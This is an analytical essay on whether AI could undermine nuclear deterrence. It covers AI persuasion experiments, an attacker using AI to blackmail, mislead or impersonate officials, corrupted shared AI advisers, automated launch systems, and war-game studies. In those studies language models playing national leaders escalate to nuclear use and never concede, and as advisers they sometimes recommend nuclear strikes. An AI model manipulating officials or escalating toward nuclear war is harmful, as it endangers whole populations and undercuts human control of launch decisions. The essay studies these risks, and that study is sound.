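*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can change people's minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who had 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

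The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
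| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place, but they still lost.

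AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The claims did not have to be true, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were false.

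In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when very little money is involved. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, found that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour.

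Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

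### From a survey to a hostile country

Persuading a rival's public would give dominance if people then chose a government that disarmed or gave in. This is possible in a democracy. In 1987 the Labour Party fought a British general election on a promise to give up the country's nuclear weapons, though it lost. But the persuasion would take years, and until it worked, the existing government could still retaliate without holding a vote.

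The participants in these experiments had volunteered and were paid to have the conversation. A hostile government would try to block such conversations. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio stations for most of the Cold War, and China now blocks most foreign social networks and chatbots. Closed countries are therefore harder to target than open ones, so AI persuasion may be more useful to China against the United States than to the United States against China.

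Even in an open country, getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive each message is. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but that doesn't show that it works. Older operations have an unimpressive record. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied American Twitter users during the 2016 election and found no meaningful link between seeing posts from Russian influence accounts and changes in attitudes or voting.

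People may also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaigner or a campaign chatbot, and reported that they reacted worse both to attempts at persuasion and to the use of AI. This is weak evidence about real conversations, since people cannot always predict their reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that telling readers that AI wrote a message has not so far made it less persuasive, but knowing that it came from an enemy government might.

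The most likely target of AI persuasion is a promise to defend an ally, because the will to keep such promises is already in doubt. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. If AI made Americans a little less willing to risk nuclear war for Taiwan or Estonia, an attacker might gain a great deal there. But the attacker would still have no reason to think the United States would not respond to an attack on New York.

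### Could AI control the leaders?

An attacker that controlled the few people who can order retaliation would not need to persuade the public. It could try to convince them that retaliation was pointless, feed them false information, or blackmail them. Spies have long used these methods, but they need a lot of time for each target. AI could search stolen messages for debts and affairs, then write to thousands of officials, imitating people they trust.

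Intelligence services have sometimes changed important decisions this way. In April 1972, the West German opposition fell two votes short of removing Chancellor Willy Brandt. East German intelligence, which wanted him to stay, had paid an opposition member of parliament 50,000 marks. The payment may have kept Brandt in office, but East Germany could not control what he did. He resigned two years later, after the police arrested one of his aides as an East German spy.

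An attacker's chance of preventing retaliation by compromising officials depends on how many of them must agree to retaliate. Suppose the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of compromising each of five officials, independently of the others. If any one official could order retaliation alone, the attacker would have to compromise all five, and its chance of doing so would be about 0.2 per cent (0.3^5). If all five had to agree, compromising one would be enough, and the attacker's chance would be about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7^5). Rules that require several people to agree help protect a country from a launch by one deranged official, but they also make it easier for an enemy to block retaliation.

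In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear attack. A successor takes over if the president dies, but not if an enemy has talked the president out of retaliating. The officials' chances are not really independent either. If they all used the same AI adviser, an attacker that corrupted it could mislead all of them at once. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever supplies the most persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models argue for. The great powers can build their own models, but a smaller nuclear state might depend on a foreign one.

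No published experiment has tested AI on national leaders facing a decision of this kind. In the experiments with the debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). A head of government knows far more about the national interest than those participants knew about the issue, has advisers who will argue back, and can end the conversation.

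### Would better planning be enough?

A state with better judgement could choose the right moment for a demand, see through bluffs and split up hostile alliances. But its rival would still have its weapons and the will to use them, so it could retaliate if the state demanded too much.

Suppose two nuclear powers are dividing something worth 100, and each would rather risk war than accept less than 35. Equally skilled negotiators might settle on 50 each. A perfect negotiator who knew the rival's minimum could get 65 but no more, because the rival would refuse anything below 35. Through skill alone, a state can win everything its rival is prepared to concede, which may be a lot. To win more, it would have to change what the rival wants or make refusal worse for the rival.

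The best-known test of AI as a negotiator used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players make and break alliances by private message. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games online, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents, and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents did not know that one player was a machine. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and a board that everyone can see, whereas governments argue about the rules and hide many of their capabilities.

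AI has also become better at forecasting. In October 2025, expert human forecasters still outperformed the best language models on ForecastBench, which scores predictions about real events, but newer models may have closed the gap. Forecasting what a rival will refuse to give up helps a state avoid a war over it, but does not help the state take it.

The persuasion experiments suggest that diplomacy would not suit AI's main strength, which is speed. Governments can take days to answer a proposal, so a machine that writes 300 words in a second would have little advantage over a good team of diplomats. The News India Times opinion column *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* argues that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. A government may wait years to learn whether a concession prevented a war, and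 even then cannot be sure. The column also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. The factories that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent.

### What could a superintelligence not do?

Fearon complains that debates about superintelligence easily turn into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything physically possible, someone can answer every proposed defence by imagining a cleverer attack. He thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do.

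*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND paper by Geist and Alvin Moon that Fearon cites, looks for limits in the laws of physics and in computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. As in Geist's argument about sensor fusion, the number of possibilities can grow too fast for any computer to check them all. For example, a planner looking for the best possible alliance among 60 states would have about a billion billion (2^60) combinations to compare.

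But a diplomat only needs a good alliance, not the best possible one. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern methods that solve every case of a problem. The objection is right for most of diplomacy, but the broader claim goes too far, since complexity results may matter for sensor fusion when an attacker has to find every launcher.

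Fearon adds other limits. For example, a general can hide a plan of attack by choosing it at random, just as random choice can hide a missile launcher's next route. But if the general only tried to be unpredictable, AI could find patterns, because people are bad at making random choices.

An intelligent attacker usually gets around a limit by undermining the assumptions behind it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a very capable AI is more likely to do this than to break the limit itself. For example, Soviet spies in the 1940s used a code that is mathematically unbreakable as long as nobody uses the same key twice. But Soviet clerks had printed some keys twice, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages.

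Missing information is harder to overcome. Fearon argues that AI will not be able to predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a particular year, just as it will not be able to predict next week's lottery numbers, because too much depends on small events that nobody can observe. AI could still estimate the odds, but there have been too few comparable crises to test whether its estimates are accurate. Even a perfect record over ten crises would be weak evidence that an adviser was more than 90 per cent accurate, because an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

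Fearon's last limit is that a group may have no policy that the majority likes best. Suppose three ministers rank three policies. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no adviser can find a favorite. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings can avoid all such problems and still meet a few mild conditions of fairness. This limits how well AI could govern a free society, but it would not stop a conqueror, who can ignore what the ministers want.

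### Do these limits rule out dominance?

Most of these limits rule out perfect prediction, which a state doesn't usually need. William Rapaport similarly argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that building AI may not require a perfect theory of the human mind. Toby Walsh, who is sceptical about runaway machine intelligence, accepted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the physical limits on machines are probably much higher than those on human brains. A comment on the forum LessWrong, headed *superintelligence is not omniscience*, describes AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than a human. Such a system would not know everything, but it could still beat any human government at most things.

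A small advantage is usually enough to win most of a long series of ordinary disputes. A state with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 100 independent disputes has about an 82 per cent chance of winning more than half of them. Against a nuclear-armed rival, small risks of error also add up. If a state pushes its rival as far as it thinks it can without causing a nuclear war, and has a 99 per cent chance of being right each time, it has about a 63 per cent chance of being wrong at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). The limits therefore still allow AI to make a state richer, better informed and more successful, but they matter most when a single error could lead to the destruction of its cities.

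### How far is this from mind control?

Fearon argues that AI will not end nuclear deterrence, but he makes an exception for mind control. He thinks a disarming first strike is unlikely unless AI enables "highly effective targeted mind control" and one side gets it first. He thinks guaranteeing a perfect defence would require nearly universal control. The difference makes sense because an attacker might prevent a missile launch by controlling a few dozen people, whereas almost anyone could help to smuggle in a bomb.

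Present evidence is far from showing that AI could give dominance through persuasion or better judgement. Among participants who at first opposed the change in British policy they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. If AI could persuade officials to give up retaliation just as easily, and any of ten officials could order it, the chance of persuading all ten independently would be about 0.06 per cent (0.48^10). Giving up retaliation is also much harder to accept than a change in British policy, and the officials would have to stay persuaded after their cities had been attacked.

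AI persuasion has improved quickly from early systems that did no better than people on average. But if AI's advantage comes from giving people more to read, that advantage may be close to its limit. AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, and most people could read only about 3,400 in 14 minutes, even without stopping to reply. To go much further, AI would have to find words that persuade far better or a way to keep people talking for months. Nobody has shown that AI can find such words, and a frightened government could cut off the access needed for months of conversation.

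A government could also make its leaders' opinions matter less by delegating the decision to launch or automating it, as Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to do. Persuasion cannot stop an automatic launch, even one triggered by a false alarm.

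## Would AI make crises harder to control and relative strength harder to judge?

A government that lets a machine order retaliation is harder to disarm or blackmail, but more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. Waltz assumed that states would not have to choose between these risks. Even without destroying any missiles, AI could undermine that assumption and the others he made about old weapons, rough estimates and the balance between two great powers.

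### Would fear of a first strike make states fire sooner?

A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can delegate the decision to fire, or automate part of it. It can also adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A rogue officer, a software fault or a false alarm could then start a war.

The Soviet Union developed a partly automated nuclear launch system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Russia reportedly still has it, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack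 endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". This may refer to standing orders to officers rather than a machine.

Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon until 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the danger depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. A state that trusts its submarines can wait out a suspected attack, so it has little reason to hand warning or launch decisions to unproven software, but one that expects to lose its weapons within half an hour may take the risk. Horowitz therefore thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. Dictators may also prefer software because officers who secretly oppose the regime could disobey orders.

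Horowitz also gives reasons for calm. Leaders usually want to keep such an important decision for themselves, and armed forces are wary of systems they cannot fully test. He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet, because states have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems. Confidence in their ability to retaliate has not always made states cautious. The United States had submarines at sea during the false alarm of 1979 and still kept the option of launching on warning. But if Horowitz is broadly right, an AI programme could make war more likely by making a rival doubt that its own submarines were safe, even if the programme never found one.

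### Could AI make false alarms less dangerous?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

AI might reduce false alarms, but most alarms would still be false because real attacks are so unlikely. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every five years and never misses a real attack, and the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year. The chance that any given alarm is real is then about 0.5 per cent (0.001/0.201). If AI removed nine out of ten false alarms, that chance would rise to about 5 per cent.

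The same alarm is much more convincing in a crisis. If a leader believes there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack this week, the original system's alarm would seem about 93 per cent likely to be real. That figure depends mostly on the leader's prior belief, which may be wrong. Anything that makes leaders expect a disarming strike will therefore make false alarms more dangerous, even if the sensors stay the same.

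AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile from a submarine takes ten minutes to arrive and officers need four minutes to confirm the launch. If AI cut the confirmation time to one minute, the leader would have nine minutes to decide instead of six. Horowitz suggests that the extra time could help people think more carefully and recognise a false alarm.

But developers would have to train the software on simulations, because nobody has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack. People may also trust it too much, which is known as automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments showed it was wrong. An officer in Petrov's position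 might well have believed the software if he had seen it be right for years.

A country that trusts its submarines to survive an attack should still be able to meet Waltz's condition that it need not fire early. AI will probably make this harder for a country with a more vulnerable force, and better warning would only partly make up for that.

### Have nuclear states promised to keep people in control?

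Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further than most such statements by promising a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

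None of these statements explains exactly what the person has to do. Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, cited in the Modern War Institute article, points out that the promises often don't make clear whether they cover assessing early warnings or advising on targets. In March 2025, the head of US Strategic Command told senators that AI would help speed up human decisions. A president with five minutes to read an AI system's summary of an attack would still formally be in control, but the summary might largely determine what the president did.

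### What happens when language models play national leaders?

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows, for each model, the share of games in which it reached a given level.

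| Model | Nuclear alerts or displays | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland. The percentages are based on few games, since each model played only 14 times, counting the game against itself as two. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out war twice, both times because of a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war in one game.

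No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks were also poor deterrents, as the opponent backed down after only a quarter of the 268 such actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference, but the results show that a model that seems cautious in one test may not be cautious in another.

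The rules probably encouraged escalation. Every game produced a winner, nobody could die, and the briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Some scenarios presented the opportunity as one that might never come again. Only models played, so we cannot tell how much further they went than human players would have.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, tested models as advisers instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation, and the team varied the country being advised and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7). Nearly all of these were threats. Every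 model recommended an attack in less than 2 per cent of its answers, except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never did.

The models' answers were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which Touchent found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

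These tests had limits too. The models could choose only from a fixed list, and four of the five options in a crisis involved threatening or using force. When the team added "None of the above" for a small sample, the models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. No human experts answered the same questions for comparison.

The difference between the two studies suggests that a long contest is more dangerous than a single question. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear attack on each turn, it would choose at least one in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16). In Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns, the models used nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of games. The deadlines, the pressure to win and an opponent that also escalates probably explain part of the gap.

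Weaker models had already shown similar tendencies in 2024. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), an early study put five models through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions and found that all were prone to sudden escalation. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated U.S.-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, though the game had no nuclear options.

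Waltz's condition about control still holds formally, since no government has said that it will let a language model order a launch. The more immediate danger is that bad advice from a model will reach the people who can order one. An adviser can check whether a model's answer is stable by asking the same question many times, but a stable answer may still be wrong. Of the eight models Jensen tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent in the escalation scenarios and recommended a nuclear attack most often.

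### Can a state tell how strong its rival's AI is?

A rough count of warheads is usually good enough, as Waltz argued. If the United States believes China has 600 warheads and the true number is 500 or 700, a nuclear war would still be a disaster. Satellites can also detect silos and submarine bases, and a country needs years to build many more.

AI leaves fewer traces than nuclear weapons. After the Soviet test of 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials did not believe the Soviet Union had the bomb. The Modern War Institute article predicts no such clue when a country first gets superintelligent AI. A rival might see a new data centre and estimate its electricity use, but could not tell from that how good the software was. The estimate could also be out of date within months.

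Small errors in judging relative strength may also matter, because a slight improvement in an attacker's chance of destroying each weapon can make it far more likely to destroy them all. If that improvement came from better tracking software, the defender would have to know how good the software was to know how safe its weapons were.

Overrating an attacker's software can be dangerous on either side. The attacker might launch a strike that fails, and the defender might adopt launch on warning unnecessarily. But an attacker that doubts its software may hold back, much as doubt held American leaders back in 1961.

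Waltz's wide margin for error still applies to the damage that surviving nuclear weapons would do, but AI makes it harder to judge how many would survive. In conflicts without nuclear weapons, such as a drone war over an island, AI would bring back the uncertainty that Waltz blamed for many conventional wars.

### Do AI systems have to fight each other?

Brodie thought old missiles would stay useful because missiles, unlike battleships, do not have to fight their own kind. But AI systems often have to compete with each other. Software that searches a network for flaws competes with software that repairs them, and software that recognises missile trucks competes with software that designs decoys. If an attacker's new AI finds 100 flaws in a network and the defender's older AI finds and repairs 95 of them, the attacker can still use the other five, and one may be enough. An AI system that was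 excellent last year could therefore become outdated, as older battleships did when the *Dreadnought* was built.

A missile on a submarine at sea does not have this problem, because it can destroy a city regardless of how good its owner's AI is. Some ways of protecting it, such as patrol routes chosen by rolling dice and codes printed on paper, also work without AI. So Waltz's condition that weapons do not become obsolete still holds for nuclear warheads, but not for the AI systems that states might use to hide them, warn of attacks or carry orders. A state that made its deterrent depend on those systems would have to keep improving them as fast as its rival improved its own.

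### Would a faster race be clearer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race to AGI could be safer if rivals could follow each other's progress. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

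Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect its politics. If both sides' systems produced similar forecasts, each side would be less likely to misread the other. But both forecasts could contain the same mistake, and Kreps accepts that governments might trust them too much.

Kreps's argument assumes that governments can see published test results, the size of each other's computing facilities and some of what companies disclose about their models. Most of the benefit seems to come from this openness rather than from speed. A slow, open race would provide the same information and leave more time to respond to it. A fast race conducted in secret could leave each side guessing about a rival that was changing every month. Kreps admits that a state that hides its progress may gain an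 advantage over one that does not.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. He also expects advanced AI much sooner than Kreps, who assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so governments would gain little by trying to shorten it.

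### Could AI make hiding and checking safer?

Deception can make war less likely when it hides weapons, but it is much more dangerous when it corrupts warnings or orders. Underwater drones, for example, could imitate a missile submarine. An attacker that cannot trust its picture of the enemy's forces has less reason to strike first, as the Modern War Institute article points out. But AI could also insert false images into a satellite feed or imitate a general's voice. If this affected a warning or command system, leaders might see an attack that was not happening, or fear that their own weapons would not fire when ordered.

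Rivals could agree to leave each other's warning systems alone, but would have trouble checking that the other side was keeping its word. AI might make some other agreements easier to check, because software could compare years of satellite pictures and count missile launchers more reliably than human analysts can. But the same pictures would show an attacker where the launchers were.

AI itself would be harder to inspect. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use, which would show how much computing a country has but not how the country uses it. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that full verification would expose too many military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. A country could still cheat by secretly using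 civilian systems for military research.

Horowitz suggests a more modest agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous incidents at sea. States would share information about their autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, making rivals less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. This could stop an accident from turning into a war, though it would not reveal who was ahead in AI.

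### Could two AI powers still balance each other?

The superpowers Waltz described could respond to each other by building more weapons at home. AI powers can rely on the same response only if extra effort lets the weaker one keep up. Suppose both double their AI capability every year, on some agreed measure, and one is eight months behind. The leader's AI is then about 1.6 times as capable (2^(8/12)). If the leader's AI begins to speed up the research that improves it, so that its capability doubles every six months while the rival's still doubles every year, it will be about 6.3 times as capable after two years. The rival would have to double its own rate of progress to stop falling further behind, and a larger budget might not be enough to do that.

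The rival could still stay safe by spending its money on submarines, shelters and decoys instead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the losers completely. They point out that without such dominance, the losers might eventually catch up. So even if the weaker power cannot keep up in AI, it can still balance the stronger one as long as its own nuclear forces remain secure.

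AI powers would also be less self-sufficient than Waltz's superpowers. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines, so the United States would again have to worry about other countries' safety and loyalty. Kreps adds that private companies lead much of AI development and their plans may differ from their governments' plans. A rival that saw a company speed up its work might not know whether the government had ordered it.

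The world would also be less bipolar, because the leading AI powers are not the two largest nuclear powers. Russia has far more warheads than China but is far behind it in AI. If the United States built a system to track Chinese missile trucks, it could probably track Russian ones too, and Russia might respond by putting more missiles on alert. A U.S. ally could create a similar risk. South Korea already has plans to destroy North Korean missiles with conventional weapons, and better AI tracking would make those plans more threatening. If North Korea then decided to launch at the first warning, a false alarm in Pyongyang could draw the United States and China into a nuclear crisis that neither had started.

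## Is second place as tolerable in an AI race as in a nuclear one?

A state can live with second place in an arms race if the leader cannot use its lead to do much harm. China had a far smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States or the Soviet Union for decades, and neither of them invaded it. Whether a state could be as safe behind a rival with superhuman AI depends on what the state would still have after losing the race.

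### Why a small arsenal can be enough

If minimal deterrence is right, second place in a nuclear arms race is bearable as long as a few weapons can survive an attack. In 1981 the United States had about 10,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 6,000. Waltz wrote that Americans were no better and no worse off with this lead than they had been with a larger one.

Waltz's hardest case was whether China could deter the Soviet Union. In 1979 an analyst using the pseudonym Justin Galen estimated that China had 120 to 160 missiles that could reach Soviet territory, many of them unreliable, and 80 obsolete bombers. Galen thought the Soviet Union had located almost all of them. Waltz replied that locating almost all of them was not enough. The ten largest Soviet cities had about a quarter of the country's industry and urban population, and he could think of nothing the Soviet Union wanted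 from China that was worth risking even a few of those cities.

In the 1990s, some thirty years after its first nuclear test, China still had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States. This is good evidence that a state can survive as a distant second, although neither superpower had a strong reason to conquer China.

### Who needs more than the minimum?

American governments have never accepted minimal deterrence for themselves. The strategist Keith Payne (not the Payne who ran war games with language models) noted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *2016 United States Strategic Command Deterrence Symposium Special Edition* that proposals for a minimal American force ranged from a few weapons to several hundred. One group of Air Force authors proposed 311. Payne objected that nobody can know the right number, because it changes with the opponent and the dispute.

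He also pointed out that the United States has promised to protect more than 30 allies, and that a threat to destroy Russian cities on their behalf might not be believed. Waltz thought such worries were exaggerated. He added that smaller nuclear states do not have this problem, because they have to protect only themselves.

Payne's other main concern was what a president could do if deterrence failed. A president with a small force aimed at cities could only order an attack that McNamara in 1962 called "tantamount to suicide". A larger and more varied force could hit military targets instead, which might limit the damage to the United States.

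These are good reasons for a leading power to want more than the minimum, but they do not show that a state in second place needs more to survive. Better counterforce weapons are a more serious problem for the second-place state. If it wants 30 warheads to survive an attack that would destroy 90 per cent of its force, it needs 300. If the attack would destroy 95 per cent, it needs 600, and at 99 per cent it needs 3,000. So a state that believes in minimal deterrence may still have to build a large arsenal.

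The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* makes a different objection, that even a small arsenal could make a state bolder because contests of nerve reward the side that takes more risks. Its main example is the Soviet Union, whose foreign policy hardened soon after its first nuclear test in 1949, when it was still far behind the United States. The timing is weak evidence that the bomb caused this, since Mao's Communists had also just won the Chinese civil war. But if the article is right, second place may be fairly comfortable for the weaker state and still make the world more dangerous.

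### China's build-up

China no longer seems content with a small arsenal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* estimated that China had about 620 warheads in July, with more in production, and that its arsenal was probably growing faster than any other. That is only about 5 per cent of the world total, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimated at 12,187 warheads in January.

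The speed of the build-up is harder to judge. Dawn (2025) reported the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate that China had added about 100 warheads a year since 2023. A year later, Yeni Şafak's *Asian nuclear powers expand arsenals as China adds warheads* (2026) reported that the institute's estimate of China's arsenal had risen by only 20 warheads. But China had loaded hundreds of missiles into its new silos in the north and was working on 30 more launch sites in the east, so the smaller rise does not show that it is losing interest in the build-up.

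China may be expanding its arsenal and still want only a minimal deterrent. If it feared that American improvements would let an attack destroy 95 per cent of its weapons instead of 90, it would have to double its arsenal for the same number to survive. Or it may want more than a minimal deterrent, for example to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. The number of warheads fits either explanation. But the build-up suggests that the size of a tolerable second-place arsenal depends on what the leader can do, so a leader that used AI to improve its counterforce weapons should expect its rivals to build more.

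### What could second place in AI cost?

Extra nuclear weapons lose most of their value once a state has enough of them. Nobody knows of a similar threshold for AI. A better system may make discoveries that a weaker one cannot, and in some uses, such as attacking and defending computer networks, the two compete directly. A state therefore cannot judge whether its AI is good enough without considering how good its rival's is.

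Second place could still be quite comfortable. A country whose AI was several months behind could use it to develop medicines, write software and run factories, even if the leader did all of this better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29.

They also expect the state behind to find ways of staying close, such as stealing the leader's models. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would reliably stop a well-funded government that had made the theft a top priority. The gap could still become very large if AI took over AI research. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case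 no country would dominate the others.

Coming second in an AI race could mean anything from slower economic growth to the loss of independence. The best-known arguments about such a race usually assume an outcome near the worst case.

### A model in which waiting brings no safety

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the decision to launch a nuclear first strike with the decision to deploy AGI. In the nuclear case, a successful strike is worth V to the attacker and has a chance p of success. The strike costs I whatever happens, and the retaliation after a failed strike does damage D. The attacker comes out ahead only if V is greater than

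V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, V must exceed about 122 for striking to be worthwhile. At 50 per cent, V must exceed 1,020. The threshold rises with D, which is how deterrence normally works. A state that decides not to strike stays at peace and loses nothing.

In the AI case, p is the chance that the AGI stays under control, and D is the damage if it does not. This damage falls equally on both countries, whichever of them deployed the system. If the AGI works, the state that deployed it gets most of its value V and the other state gets a share S. The expected payoffs are:

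- for the state that deploys first, (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the other state, SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected damage, (1 − p)D, is the same in both positions, so it doesn't affect which is better, however large D is. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)p). Tan assumes that S is close to zero because he expects AGI to let the winner dominate the loser in every field. With p at 0.9, the threshold is then only about 11.

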